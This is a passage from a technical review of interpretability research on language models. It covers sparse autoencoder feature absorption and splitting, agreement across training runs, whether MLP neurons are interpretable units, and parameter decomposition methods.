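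Call the two directions p (the parent, like "starts with S") and c (the child, like "short"). The correct dictionary activates both units when both features are present. The absorbing one has a unit for p, which it activates only when c is absent, and a unit for p + c. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, but their sparsity differs:

| | Correct dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
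| p alone (20% of inputs) | one active unit, L1 of 1 | one active unit, L1 of 1 |
| p and c together (5%) | two active units, L1 of 2 | one active unit, L1 of 1.41 |
| Average L1 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The L1 figure is 1.41 because p + c has length √2 and dictionary directions have length 1. An ordinary encoder can easily implement the absorbing solution, because a row equal to p − c gives 1 when only the parent is present and 0 when the child is present too. Training therefore moves towards the wrong dictionary, even though the true features are linear, sparse and perpendicular.

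To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens on which the probe identified the right letter but every dictionary feature for that letter was off. They counted such a token as absorption if ablating one other feature had a clearly larger effect than ablating any of the rest, and that feature's direction partly matched the probe's. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The count is conservative because it omits cases where several features share the absorbed part or the main feature is only weakened.

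The Arabic feature in A/1 did not activate on the prefix "al-", which another feature covered. This resembles absorption, and testing whether the narrower feature also contains the broader one's direction would show whether it is.

### Matryoshka dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE attacks the problem by changing what the autoencoder has to reconstruct. It puts its units in a fixed order and chooses several cut-off points, say the first 512 units, the first 4,096 and all 16,384. Each group must rebuild the activation vector without the units that come after it, and the training loss adds up the errors:

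loss = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖², summed over the cut-offs m

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m units. In the example with p and c, suppose the parent's unit is in the first group and the child's is not. If the parent's unit is off when both features are present, the first group reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. If the unit stays on, the error is 1. Since both features are present on 5% of inputs, turning the unit off adds 0.05 to the average error but reduces the average L1 by only 0.03. Keeping it on therefore gives a lower loss unless the sparsity penalty is large.

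One drawback of the method is that its first group is a small dictionary, so it is subject to hedging. If only the first group's error counted, and ignoring the constant vector, the best direction for the parent's unit would tilt about 13 degrees towards the child. The later groups also affect this direction, so the actual tilt will differ. Still, a Matryoshka SAE partly exchanges one error for another. Its results on planted features in the synthetic benchmarks were also mixed. The researcher has to choose the cut-offs, so the method doesn't reveal how many general features the model has.

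### A theory in which dictionaries converge

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the strongest recent defence of a correct set. It begins with a uniqueness theorem, which assumes that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K feature directions from a list of M. It also assumes that no combination of up to 2K of these directions comes close to cancelling out, and that every set of K features occurs somewhere, with intensities that vary freely. Under these assumptions, any different dictionary that describes all the vectors exactly must allow at least K active features per vector, and if it has fewer than M directions, it must sometimes use at least 2K.

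Nine units can describe the coloured shapes with one active instead of two, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because the shapes break its last assumption in two ways. Blue and red never occur together, and if every intensity is 1, a blue square always gives the same vector. If blue and square could vary in strength separately, a single "blue square" direction would no longer fit. Whether the theorem applies to a model therefore depends on whether the model's features combine as freely as it assumes. Features of language often don't, since a passage is rarely in both Korean and base64.

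Peng and colleagues study dictionaries too small to hold every true feature. They show that if no feature depends too closely on another and the limit on active features is right, such a dictionary recovers the most common features, and a larger one keeps them and adds rarer ones. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the proof covers only on the order of √m features in a dictionary of size m, or about 64 out of 4,096 before a constant factor. In simulations, the dictionaries recovered many more.

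They tested this on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, with TopK dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 73% of the directions in one 4,096-feature dictionary, and 69% in the other, had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions. Principal components, which depend heavily on the data, had a median overlap of 1%.

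These figures are evidence against the view that features simply keep splitting. But a match only requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and an equal mixture of two perpendicular features has a similarity of 0.707 with each. A "blue square" direction could therefore count as a match for "blue" or "square", though the one-to-one matching prevents it from counting for both. Embedding models also differ greatly from the MLP layer of a one-layer transformer.

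Their theory predicts that broad features that disappear as dictionaries grow will return in even larger ones, and they found such cases. One dictionary with 512 features had a feature for the prefix "a" that was active on at least 88% of examples of each narrower prefix checked, such as "ab" and "as". With 2,048 features, the corresponding unit was active on only 24% of the "ab" examples and 39% of the "as" examples, because new units detected these prefixes instead. In the largest dictionaries, detection of the broad prefix recovered.

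The return may have little to do with dictionary size, though. The smaller dictionaries allowed 32 active features and the largest allowed 128. When Peng and colleagues raised the limit to 128 for the smaller ones, the dip disappeared. This fits the experiments on planted features, where too low a limit on active features also led to the wrong directions.

Their analysis also helps to explain when absorption should happen. If the parent has intensity s and the child has intensity t, one can rewrite their sum as

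sp + tc = (s − t)p + t(p + c)

If s and t are always equal, the first term vanishes and the parent does not activate, as in the four-feature experiment. If the child is sometimes stronger than the parent, s − t is sometimes negative, and a dictionary with non-negative activations can't use this form. Peng and colleagues assume that children can be stronger. That assumption looks doubtful in early layers for a feature tied to one word, such as "short", because the same token produces much the same vector there each time.

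### Circles

The discussion so far assumes that a true feature is a single direction with a strength. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, argue that some features need two or more dimensions. Any pair of features occupies a plane, so they needed a test to tell whether a plane holds one feature or two. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some choice of axes divides it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude are an example of the first kind, and dog breeds, with one axis for each breed, are an example of the second. A feature is irreducible if no choice of axes divides it in either way.

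Engels and colleagues searched for multidimensional features by grouping dictionary directions with high cosine similarity, then reconstructing the activations from each group separately and inspecting them. In GPT-2, the days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order, and so did the months and the years of the twentieth century. Prieto and colleagues saw the months form a circle even in a network that only reconstructed lists of words, so the shape alone doesn't show that a model computes with it. To test whether models do, Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles in two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and report that both use them to add days and months.

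Two dictionary directions could span the circle's plane, with some allowance for negative values, but nearly every point would then need more than one active unit. Sparsity favours many directions spaced around the circle, with one active at a time. For a circle of radius 1 and N evenly spaced directions, the largest squared error is sin²(180°/N), which is 0.19 for seven directions and 0.004 for fifty. If every point on the circle means something, each additional unit lowers the error a little further, so the dictionary could keep splitting the model's single feature without ever reaching a final list.

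Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the points between weekdays on the circle mean anything, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They moved a weekday's activation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer and measured the effect near the output. Steps close to a day had little effect, while those in the gaps between days had a large one. In web text, the activations formed seven clusters and left the gaps empty.

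The gaps between days on the circle could represent the time of day, with Monday evening lying towards Tuesday, but the evidence for this is weak. Clock times shifted the activations in the expected direction by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted them about as much. Moving the activation halfway to the next day hardly changed the hour that the model predicted for a train, whereas moving it off the circle, along the direction that separates late from early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

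Using one unit for each of the seven days of the week would therefore lose little, so a finite list of features is still possible in this case. The list would omit the calendar order, which the models apparently use. Gupta and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to other curved representations, some of which, such as a model's degree of belief in something, are continuous by nature.

### Animals and their attributes

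Lucius Bushnaq raises a different difficulty, which applies even if every feature is a single direction. A model might have features for a thousand animals, all in a 50-dimensional space whose axes are attributes such as size and furriness. Each animal's direction is a sum of attribute directions. Some parts of the model use the animal directions, for example to look up facts about elephants. Other parts use the attributes, perhaps to work out that a furry animal could trigger someone's allergies. The size attribute might also apply to houses and economies.

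Animals and attributes are then both variables that the model uses, but no dictionary can list them all with the right activations. If furry is (1, 0), large is (0, 1) and bear is (1, 1), the activation vector for a bear can be written as one unit of bear or as one unit each of furry and large. Adding all three gives (2, 2) instead of (1, 1). Halving every activation corrects the sum, but then none of the three activations matches the value that the model uses. A dictionary of animals keeps the lookups simple but makes the allergy rule depend on connections to hundreds of animals, while a dictionary of attributes simplifies the allergy rule and complicates the lookups.

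The uniqueness theorem does not help us choose between the animal and attribute dictionaries. If one animal is present at a time, the animal dictionary has 1,000 units with one active, while the attribute dictionary has 50 units with up to 50 active. The theorem allows a smaller dictionary with at least twice as many active units, so both can be exact. It shows which description is sparse, but not which one the rest of the model uses.

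In an online discussion of the argument, several readers replied that if an elephant is only the sum of its attributes, the attributes are the basic units and the model has no separate concept of an elephant. They said it couldn't distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with all the same attributes. Bushnaq answered that some directions in the space would still be special because parts of the model respond specifically to them, and that describing the model in terms of attributes would hide this. He also suggested giving each animal some extra dimensions of its own, which answers the rabbit objection, but he thought the original problem would remain.

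This is a thought experiment, and Bushnaq only guesses that real models are often like this. But it suggests another reading of the Einstein example. Even if the Einstein direction can be split into "scientist" and "German", the dictionary may not have combined things the model keeps separate. The model might use Einstein in some places and the parts in others, in which case it would be a mistake to look for atomic units.

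### The same features in two models

Agreement between independent attempts to find features would be good evidence for a correct set. Agreement between separately trained models is called universality, and agreement between separate runs of the dictionary method on one model is called identifiability. Either could occur without the other, since repeated runs on one model could agree on features specific to that model, and two models could share features that the method recovers only some of the time.

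Bricken and colleagues measured universality by comparing A/1 with B/1, dictionaries of the same size for copies A and B. They matched each feature in A/1 to the feature in B/1 whose activations correlated best with its own over a sample of text. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They suggest that poorly matched features may come from different splittings, or from true features that only one copy learned. They also found familiar features in other researchers' models, including detectors for German and for capitalised titles.

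The gap between features and neurons is large, but the comparison favours features somewhat. Each feature has about 4,096 candidates for its best match, while each neuron has only 512. Features that respond to a single token will also match almost perfectly in any two models given the same text, even if the models learned nothing in common. Comparing A/1 with the dictionary for the shuffled model would show how much of the 0.72 comes from this.

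Agreement between features also depends on whether one compares their activations or their logit weights. The two "pone" features have an activation correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights can be negatively correlated because so few of those weights matter. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, both features give the full stop a weight of 5, and all their other weights are unrelated noise of typical size 0.1. The correlation of their weights is then only about 0.05, even though they agree on the one token they strongly promote. If the other weights were slightly negatively correlated, the overall correlation would be negative.

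Features with similar activations also had similar effects on the model's predictions of the actual next tokens, so similar activations seem to be a fair guide to similar function in a one-layer model.

### The same features in two runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared dictionaries trained on the same model that differed only in their random seed. Each pair of dictionaries saw the same activation vectors in the same order. For each pair, Paulo and Belrose matched features one to one to maximize total similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

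TopK dictionaries of 32,768 features, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M from different random seeds, shared 42% of their features. Dictionaries of 131,072 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more dictionaries increased the proportion of features with a match only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical Pythia dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight.

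Many of the unshared features are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. Shared features scored higher on average, but a single run evidently misses many interpretable features.

These percentages are compatible with the 0.72 for models A and B because the studies measured similarity differently. Bricken and colleagues compared activations and let several features share a best match, while Paulo and Belrose matched features one-to-one and required similar directions. The dictionaries also differed. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an L1 penalty than with TopK, and more in small dictionaries than in large ones. They cite earlier work in which over 90% of features agreed across seeds in smaller L1 dictionaries for GPT-2. A/1 is small and uses an L1 penalty, so its features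 are probably relatively consistent across seeds.

These results could still be compatible with the persistence that Peng and colleagues report. If the same 3,000 common features turned up in every dictionary and the rest varied at random, 73% of a 4,096-feature dictionary would persist, but two dictionaries of 32,768 would share only 9%. Paulo and Belrose did find that the most frequent features were shared by every run and the rarest by none. Frequency isn't the whole explanation, because many unshared features were also fairly common. Raising the number of active features restored the lost prefix feature in Peng and colleagues' experiments but lowered the agreement between seeds in Paulo and Belrose's. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell why the effects were different.

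Some of the disagreement comes from insufficient training. Paulo and Belrose saw more overlap after longer runs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of the features strictly matched. With 50 million, 29% did. A researcher who stopped training when the reconstruction error levelled off would therefore stop long before the features had stabilized.

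Ghosh and colleagues also cite a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that may explain much of the remaining difference between runs. Features that change with the seed contribute little to the reconstruction, and they tend to lie together in small subspaces that are the same in every run. Two sets of directions can span the same plane without sharing a direction, so the runs may find the same plane and differ only in which directions they use within it. This would favour treating some groups of features as the unit, as the weekday circle also does.

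*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* defines the goal precisely. A method is nearly identifiable if two runs with unlimited data give almost the same directions and almost the same activations on every input, apart from the order and sign of the features. The definition needs a separate condition on activations because a fixed dictionary can represent one vector in two ways, as in the pentagon example, so two encoders could produce different activations.

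The paper proposes three changes to a TopK autoencoder: negative activations, a penalty on overlaps between features that are likely to be active together, and an encoder that refines its output over five steps. On synthetic data from 4,096 random directions, the three changes together raised the average similarity of matched directions from 0.61 to above 0.99, and the activations agreed almost perfectly. On Pythia-160M, with 40 active features per token, the gains were smaller and less consistent. The last column below shows the reported overlap between the sets of active features, converted to a number out of 40.

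| Autoencoder | Similarity of matched directions | Active features in common |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | about 23 |
| With negative activations | 0.87 | about 31 |
| With the overlap penalty as well | 0.86 | about 28 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.80 | about 22 |

Simply allowing negative activations produced the features that were most stable across runs, probably because an ordinary dictionary needs separate units for a property and its opposite, and both can differ between runs. The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error but the least stable features. The researchers attribute this to the encoder being hard to train, since it was nearly perfect on synthetic data.

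A dictionary can be wrong even if every training run produces it. In the experiment with four planted features, the absorbing dictionary has a lower loss than the true one, so every run that trains well should end up with the same wrong dictionary. Disagreement between runs shows that no single run has found the complete list, but runs can agree because of the model's features, the text, or a training objective that favors one convenient description.

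## Whether neurons or weights are better units

Splitting, absorption and disagreement between runs matter only if researchers need learned dictionaries. The argument for dictionaries is that neurons respond to unrelated inputs because of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Reading the features would then require learning a dictionary of directions. During 2026 researchers challenged the observation, the explanation and the conclusion in this argument, mostly with evidence from models far larger than A and B.

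### What counts as one job

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped gather some of the original evidence against using neurons as units, including a 2023 OpenAI study that found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

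A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In models A and B the ReLU removes negative values, so each neuron has only one pole. Neurons in Qwen and Llama models are gated. Each takes two weighted sums of the residual stream, g and u, and computes

activation = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU is a smooth version of the ReLU, close to zero when g is strongly negative and close to g when g is strongly positive, so the first sum acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the sign of u determines whether the neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream or subtracts it. If a neuron adds its vector on Korean text and subtracts it on citations, each of its two poles responds to one kind of text. Both poles would count as clean, although someone who ignored the sign would call the neuron polysemantic.

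The 90% figure also depends on how weak an activation one considers. A neuron for the Titanic activates weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines, and Cammarata treats these weak activations as extensions of the same function. Cammarata puts little weight on the exact percentage and included one because early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, define a neuron's job by what it does inside the network. In a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they traced which earlier components drove a neuron's activation and how later ones used its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely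 polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what each one adds to the output. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their "John" neuron, for example, promotes that name both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judging the neuron by what activates it would count these as two functions, even though it adds the same concept in both prompts.

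| | Unit judged | One job means | Share with one job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | One sign of a neuron's activation | Related text, including weaker offshoots | About 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues | A neuron | Similar causes and effects in the network | A majority, counting neurons with one dominant mode |
| Shone and Dunlap | One occasion on which a neuron writes | No second, unrelated concept added at the same time | About 99% or more |

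These percentages can't be compared with each other, or with the specificity that Bricken and colleagues measured. The "John" neuron is still ambiguous for detecting a topic, which depends on what activates a neuron, but changing a prediction depends more on what the neuron adds. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried both uses in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The neurons they selected detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods. This is roughly what one would expect if what neurons add is less ambiguous than what activates them, though the two comparisons used different tasks.

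Tigges and colleagues also tested descriptions written by AI agents, which could run experiments on a neuron. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that strongly activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because random text seldom resembles what activates the neuron. Better evidence is that agents could use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description also repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

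Replying to both Goodfire publications in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks how far such results apply outside the prompts studied. The description would omit any mode that never appears in the test text, which could happen with one as rare as the tornado mode. But the objection applies at least as much to dictionaries, because both their descriptions and their directions depend on the text used to train them, whereas the neurons stay the same whatever text a researcher chooses.

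### Whether weak activations matter

Unrelated text tends to appear at weak activations, so neurons look much cleaner if weak activations can be ignored. Tigges and colleagues tested whether a model still works when these are set to zero. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which each MLP layer consists of many small networks and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons per layer. Keeping the 320 strongest activations and setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the loss by 2.9%.

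On the hypothetical scaling curve L = 1.7 + 0.3 × C^(−0.15), a 2.9% rise takes the loss from 2.0 to 2.058, which an ordinary model would reach with about 31% of the compute needed to reach 2.0. Even a rise this small could therefore mean that weak activations contribute a good deal.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Instead of fixing the number of neurons, the study allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model needed on each token. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. Three other families of dense models, which have no router, showed the same pattern.

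The falling share supports the claim that large models use their neurons selectively, but the rising number means there is more to explain on every token. Neither result shows that a dictionary would need fewer units. Testing this would require replacing every layer with a dictionary's reconstruction, allowing the same rise in loss and counting the active features. Explaining a single narrow behaviour also doesn't require examining 286,000 neurons.

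inneratom-ai also recounted the neurons in Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert untouched, which runs on every token. Counting its neurons too, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together was more efficient and required 12%.

Part of the apparent cleanness may come from the router. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends, so they can look selective because the router has already sorted the text. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The study did not repeat this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on token identity.

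### Whether superposition is the cause

The example of one neuron shared among four situations shows that a neuron can respond to unrelated inputs without superposition. Cammarata proposes another explanation, called recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains related meanings during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". The first and last look unrelated, but "diy" connects them.

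The two explanations make different predictions. Under superposition, features share a neuron mainly because they rarely interfere, so their meanings need not be related. Under recursive generalization, a chain of related meanings should connect the features, and researchers should be able to watch it form during training. However, people can invent such a chain between almost any two things after the fact. In a convincing test, raters would also look for connections in random mixtures of features, without knowing which mixtures came from neurons.

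Cammarata's best evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image classifier in which many early examples of polysemanticity were found. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer seemed interpretable. After ordinary architectural improvements that left the model's size and training data unchanged, Cammarata found 99 to 100% of them easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused the polysemanticity, it should have remained. Cammarata and Olah had also found the circuit that first illustrated superposition, in which a car feature appeared to spread over dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks they misinterpreted it, because no later neuron uses that combination to recover the car feature. This is good evidence about one image model, but how far it applies to language models is less clear.

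Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, makes a narrower claim. She expects language models to use nearly perpendicular directions to store extra features in the residual stream, but not in MLP neurons. The claim concerns well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since a model with room to spare has no need to compress anything. Her reasons are:

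- Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.
- The residual stream has a much greater need for compression.
- Correcting the resulting errors would probably cost more than it was worth.
- A method that splits up a model's weights found fewer active MLP parts than there were neurons.

In model A, 512 neurons write to a residual stream of only 128 dimensions, so the residual stream has a greater need for superposition than the neurons do. But there could still be superposition among the neurons. Toy networks have computed more functions than they had neurons, though the outcome depended on details such as how training penalised errors. Linsefors's other arguments address a question the toy experiments leave open, which is whether superposition among neurons helps a real model more than it harms it.

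One objection to using neurons as units is that language models store more facts than they have neurons. But Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. This suggests that a model could store many facts in a distributed code, as combinations of a smaller number of neurons that each have their own meaning, much as a few thousand words can form far more sentences.

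### Whether dictionaries give smaller circuits

Even if neurons are imperfect units, a dictionary is worth using only if it gives a better description than they do. The feature circuits of Marks and colleagues seemed to show a large advantage over neurons, but the "neurons" in that comparison were not the hidden units of MLP layers.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the verb-agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B using MLP neurons, the layer's hidden units. Circuits made of neurons were about a hundredth the size of circuits made of the MLP layer's output coordinates, and nearly as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. A better way of estimating each unit's importance removed the remaining difference.

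The original method, integrated gradients, averages slopes and can give noisy estimates in a deep model. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which treats the non-linear steps as fixed multipliers for a given input and needs one backward pass instead of ten. They used RelP only to select the neurons, then tested the selection on the unmodified model.

The experiments measured completeness as well as faithfulness. Completeness is whether the model fails when only the circuit's units are held at their averages. With about 200 neurons, both measures were nearly perfect. A separate experiment used questions that lead from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step, and steering them changed the answer.

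This removes much of the evidence that dictionaries are needed for small circuits. Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the model, so they leave no reconstruction error. But a small circuit can still contain polysemantic neurons. If a neuron responds to both plural nouns and HTTP requests, only the first meaning comes up in sentences about parents and managers. Verb agreement is also a narrow task, and a description of the whole model would have to cover every meaning of every neuron.

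Researchers also used to avoid neurons because a concept's representation seemed to change from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If so, researchers can relate neurons in different layers without learning a new set of units for each layer.

### What this means for a 512-neuron ReLU model

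The 2023 ratings conflict with the newer claims more directly than any other result. In those ratings, the median neuron of model A scored 0 and the median feature scored 12. This conflict has several possible explanations.

By 2026, agents could form a hypothesis about a neuron, write new text to test it, and revise the hypothesis. These better tools might raise the scores of model A's neurons considerably, but they don't by themselves explain why the same rater, using the same rubric, did so much better with features than with neurons.

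A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, so splitting it by sign can't separate the citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text that one neuron in model A responds to.

Size may matter most. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million MLP neurons, which leaves far more room for specialisation than 512 neurons do. Cammarata trained versions of the improved image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly interpretable. In the smaller ones, a single neuron covered many kinds of car instead of one kind. If the same holds in language, model A's neurons should have broad meanings, such as "foreign text", rather than mixtures of unrelated ones. The neuron that responds to four kinds of text looks like a counterexample, unless a better tool finds what the four have in common.

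The sparsity results also suggest caution about small models, since the smallest Gemma 3 model needed the largest share of its neurons. Model A is much smaller still, with a different activation function and only one layer, so extending that trend to it would be guesswork. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Anthropic's August 2026 study of a one-layer transformer, still assumes that neurons tend to be polysemantic.

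For now, the results on large gated models are a good reason to doubt that neurons are uninterpretable in general, but they don't overturn the ratings of model A. The direct test would be to use the 2026 tools to rate both model A's neurons and A/1's features under the same rules, with the source of each hidden. Rating neurons from the shuffled copy of model A as well would show how often the tools report a meaning that didn't come from training.

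### Splitting weights instead of activations

Neurons and dictionary features both describe activations. Another approach splits the weights that produce those activations. According to Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, the motivation is that activations are the inputs and outputs of a computation, so describing them doesn't explain the computation itself.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, call their method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices:

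W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ

Each product uvᵀ is a subcomponent, which outputs the direction u, scaled by how much of the direction v is in its input. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. The remainder Δ, which training keeps small, makes the sum exact. One possible decomposition has a subcomponent for each neuron's input weights, so VPD could in principle return the neurons themselves.

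The model should need only a few subcomponents on any one token. A second network, trained at the same time, gives every subcomponent an importance between 0 and 1 on each token. If the importance is 0, removing the subcomponent, wholly or partly, does not change the prediction. Training lowers the total importance while penalising changes in the model's output, and an extra penalty discourages subcomponents that are important on many tokens.

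VPD requires that one can remove unimportant subcomponents in any combination, because removing them all together would be too weak a test. For example, if one subcomponent raises a token's score by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the score. There are far too many combinations to try, so training uses random ones and ones that an optimiser chooses to do as much damage as possible. The method is named after the second kind.

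This requirement is meant to prevent feature splitting. For example, a layer that copies a vector of two numbers needs only two subcomponents, one for each number, but most inputs need both. A decomposition could appear sparser by having a separate subcomponent for every direction that occurs in the data. For the input (0.6, 0.8), a subcomponent that reads and writes exactly that direction gives the right output on its own. But VPD also runs the model with unimportant subcomponents left on. If the subcomponent for the direction (0.8, 0.6) is also on, it adds (0.768, 0.576), and the output becomes (1.368, 1.376). Errors like this push training towards the two general subcomponents.

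### The subcomponents of a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters and 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these remained in use after training, and an average of 205 were needed for each token.

Doubling or quadrupling the number of subcomponents available to VPD hardly changed the number in use, while the number of active transcoder features grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary. This stability is the clearest advantage of VPD over dictionaries in these experiments, although it doesn't guarantee that VPD's units are the right ones.

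The decomposition preserves the model's performance less well when it is sparse:

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training compute for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents randomly reduced | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

Keeping only the important subcomponents raises the loss by about 8.5%, nearly three times the rise allowed in the tests on neurons, so the figure of 205 isn't directly comparable with the counts from those tests. VPD balanced loss and sparsity better than transcoders when each method used its usual training objective. With matched objectives, VPD was no longer better in every case, though its results depended less on the training objective.

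To compare how coherent the units were, researchers showed a language model several examples on which a unit was active and one on which it was not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. VPD subcomponents did about as well as transcoder features trained in the usual way, but only after the researchers discarded importances below 0.1. Some subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated things, depending on whether the input's component along the direction they read was positive or negative. Splitting them by sign would separate the two, as it does for neuron poles.

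Linsefors, a co-author of the study, uses its count of active subcomponents as evidence against superposition in neurons. The model has 12,288 MLP neurons, more than the total number of subcomponents in use. The second layer has 3,072 neurons, but its two MLP matrices use only about 460 subcomponents. If each computation has its own subcomponent, these counts provide no evidence that the model performs more computations than it has neurons.

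The count is weaker evidence than it looks because VPD can merge separate computations. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a toy model in which layers of width 21 carry 64 circuits, with only one active at a time. Eight subcomponents, each combining eight circuits, would satisfy the penalty on importance. They added the penalty on frequent use to discourage this, but saw signs of merging in some decompositions. A low count, if correct, is also a problem for treating single neurons as the units, because it would mean that either several neurons often act together as one part or many of them do very little.

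One of their case studies traces how the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost". The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, which rose to 0.895 when the researchers kept only six subcomponents. Four of these carry information about "princess" to the next position through attention, and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. Removing the last step of the attention path from the full model changed its top prediction to "his".

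A harder test showed that the six subcomponents are an incomplete explanation. When an optimiser chose how much of each remaining subcomponent to leave on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005, because the six leave out the parts that keep competing predictions down. A larger circuit of 150 subcomponents, selected with this test in mind, still gave "her" a probability of 0.443. Even in the larger circuit, one of the subcomponents that carry information about "princess" also responds to scientific text.

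Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem could affect many other circuits, since most methods freeze or remove the unused units in only one way. The 200-neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues also passed a completeness test, but Arora and colleagues set neurons to their averages in both of their tests and didn't search for damaging combinations. However, failing the harder test doesn't always make an explanation useless, because an optimiser can add up tiny effects that would never combine in practice. VPD's own decomposition withstood about 20 steps of optimisation fairly well but broke down by 160, and its developers don't know how much robustness is enough.

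Researchers can also edit a subcomponent by hand. One in the third layer matters on the opening characters of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on colons elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues changed its output direction to promote the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They compared this edit with low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small correction to the same matrix. With 947 training examples, fine-tuning disturbed other predictions less than the edit did. With ten examples, fine-tuning did better than the edit on text near the emoticons but worse on text in general. The researchers chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to them, so other behaviours may be harder to edit this way.
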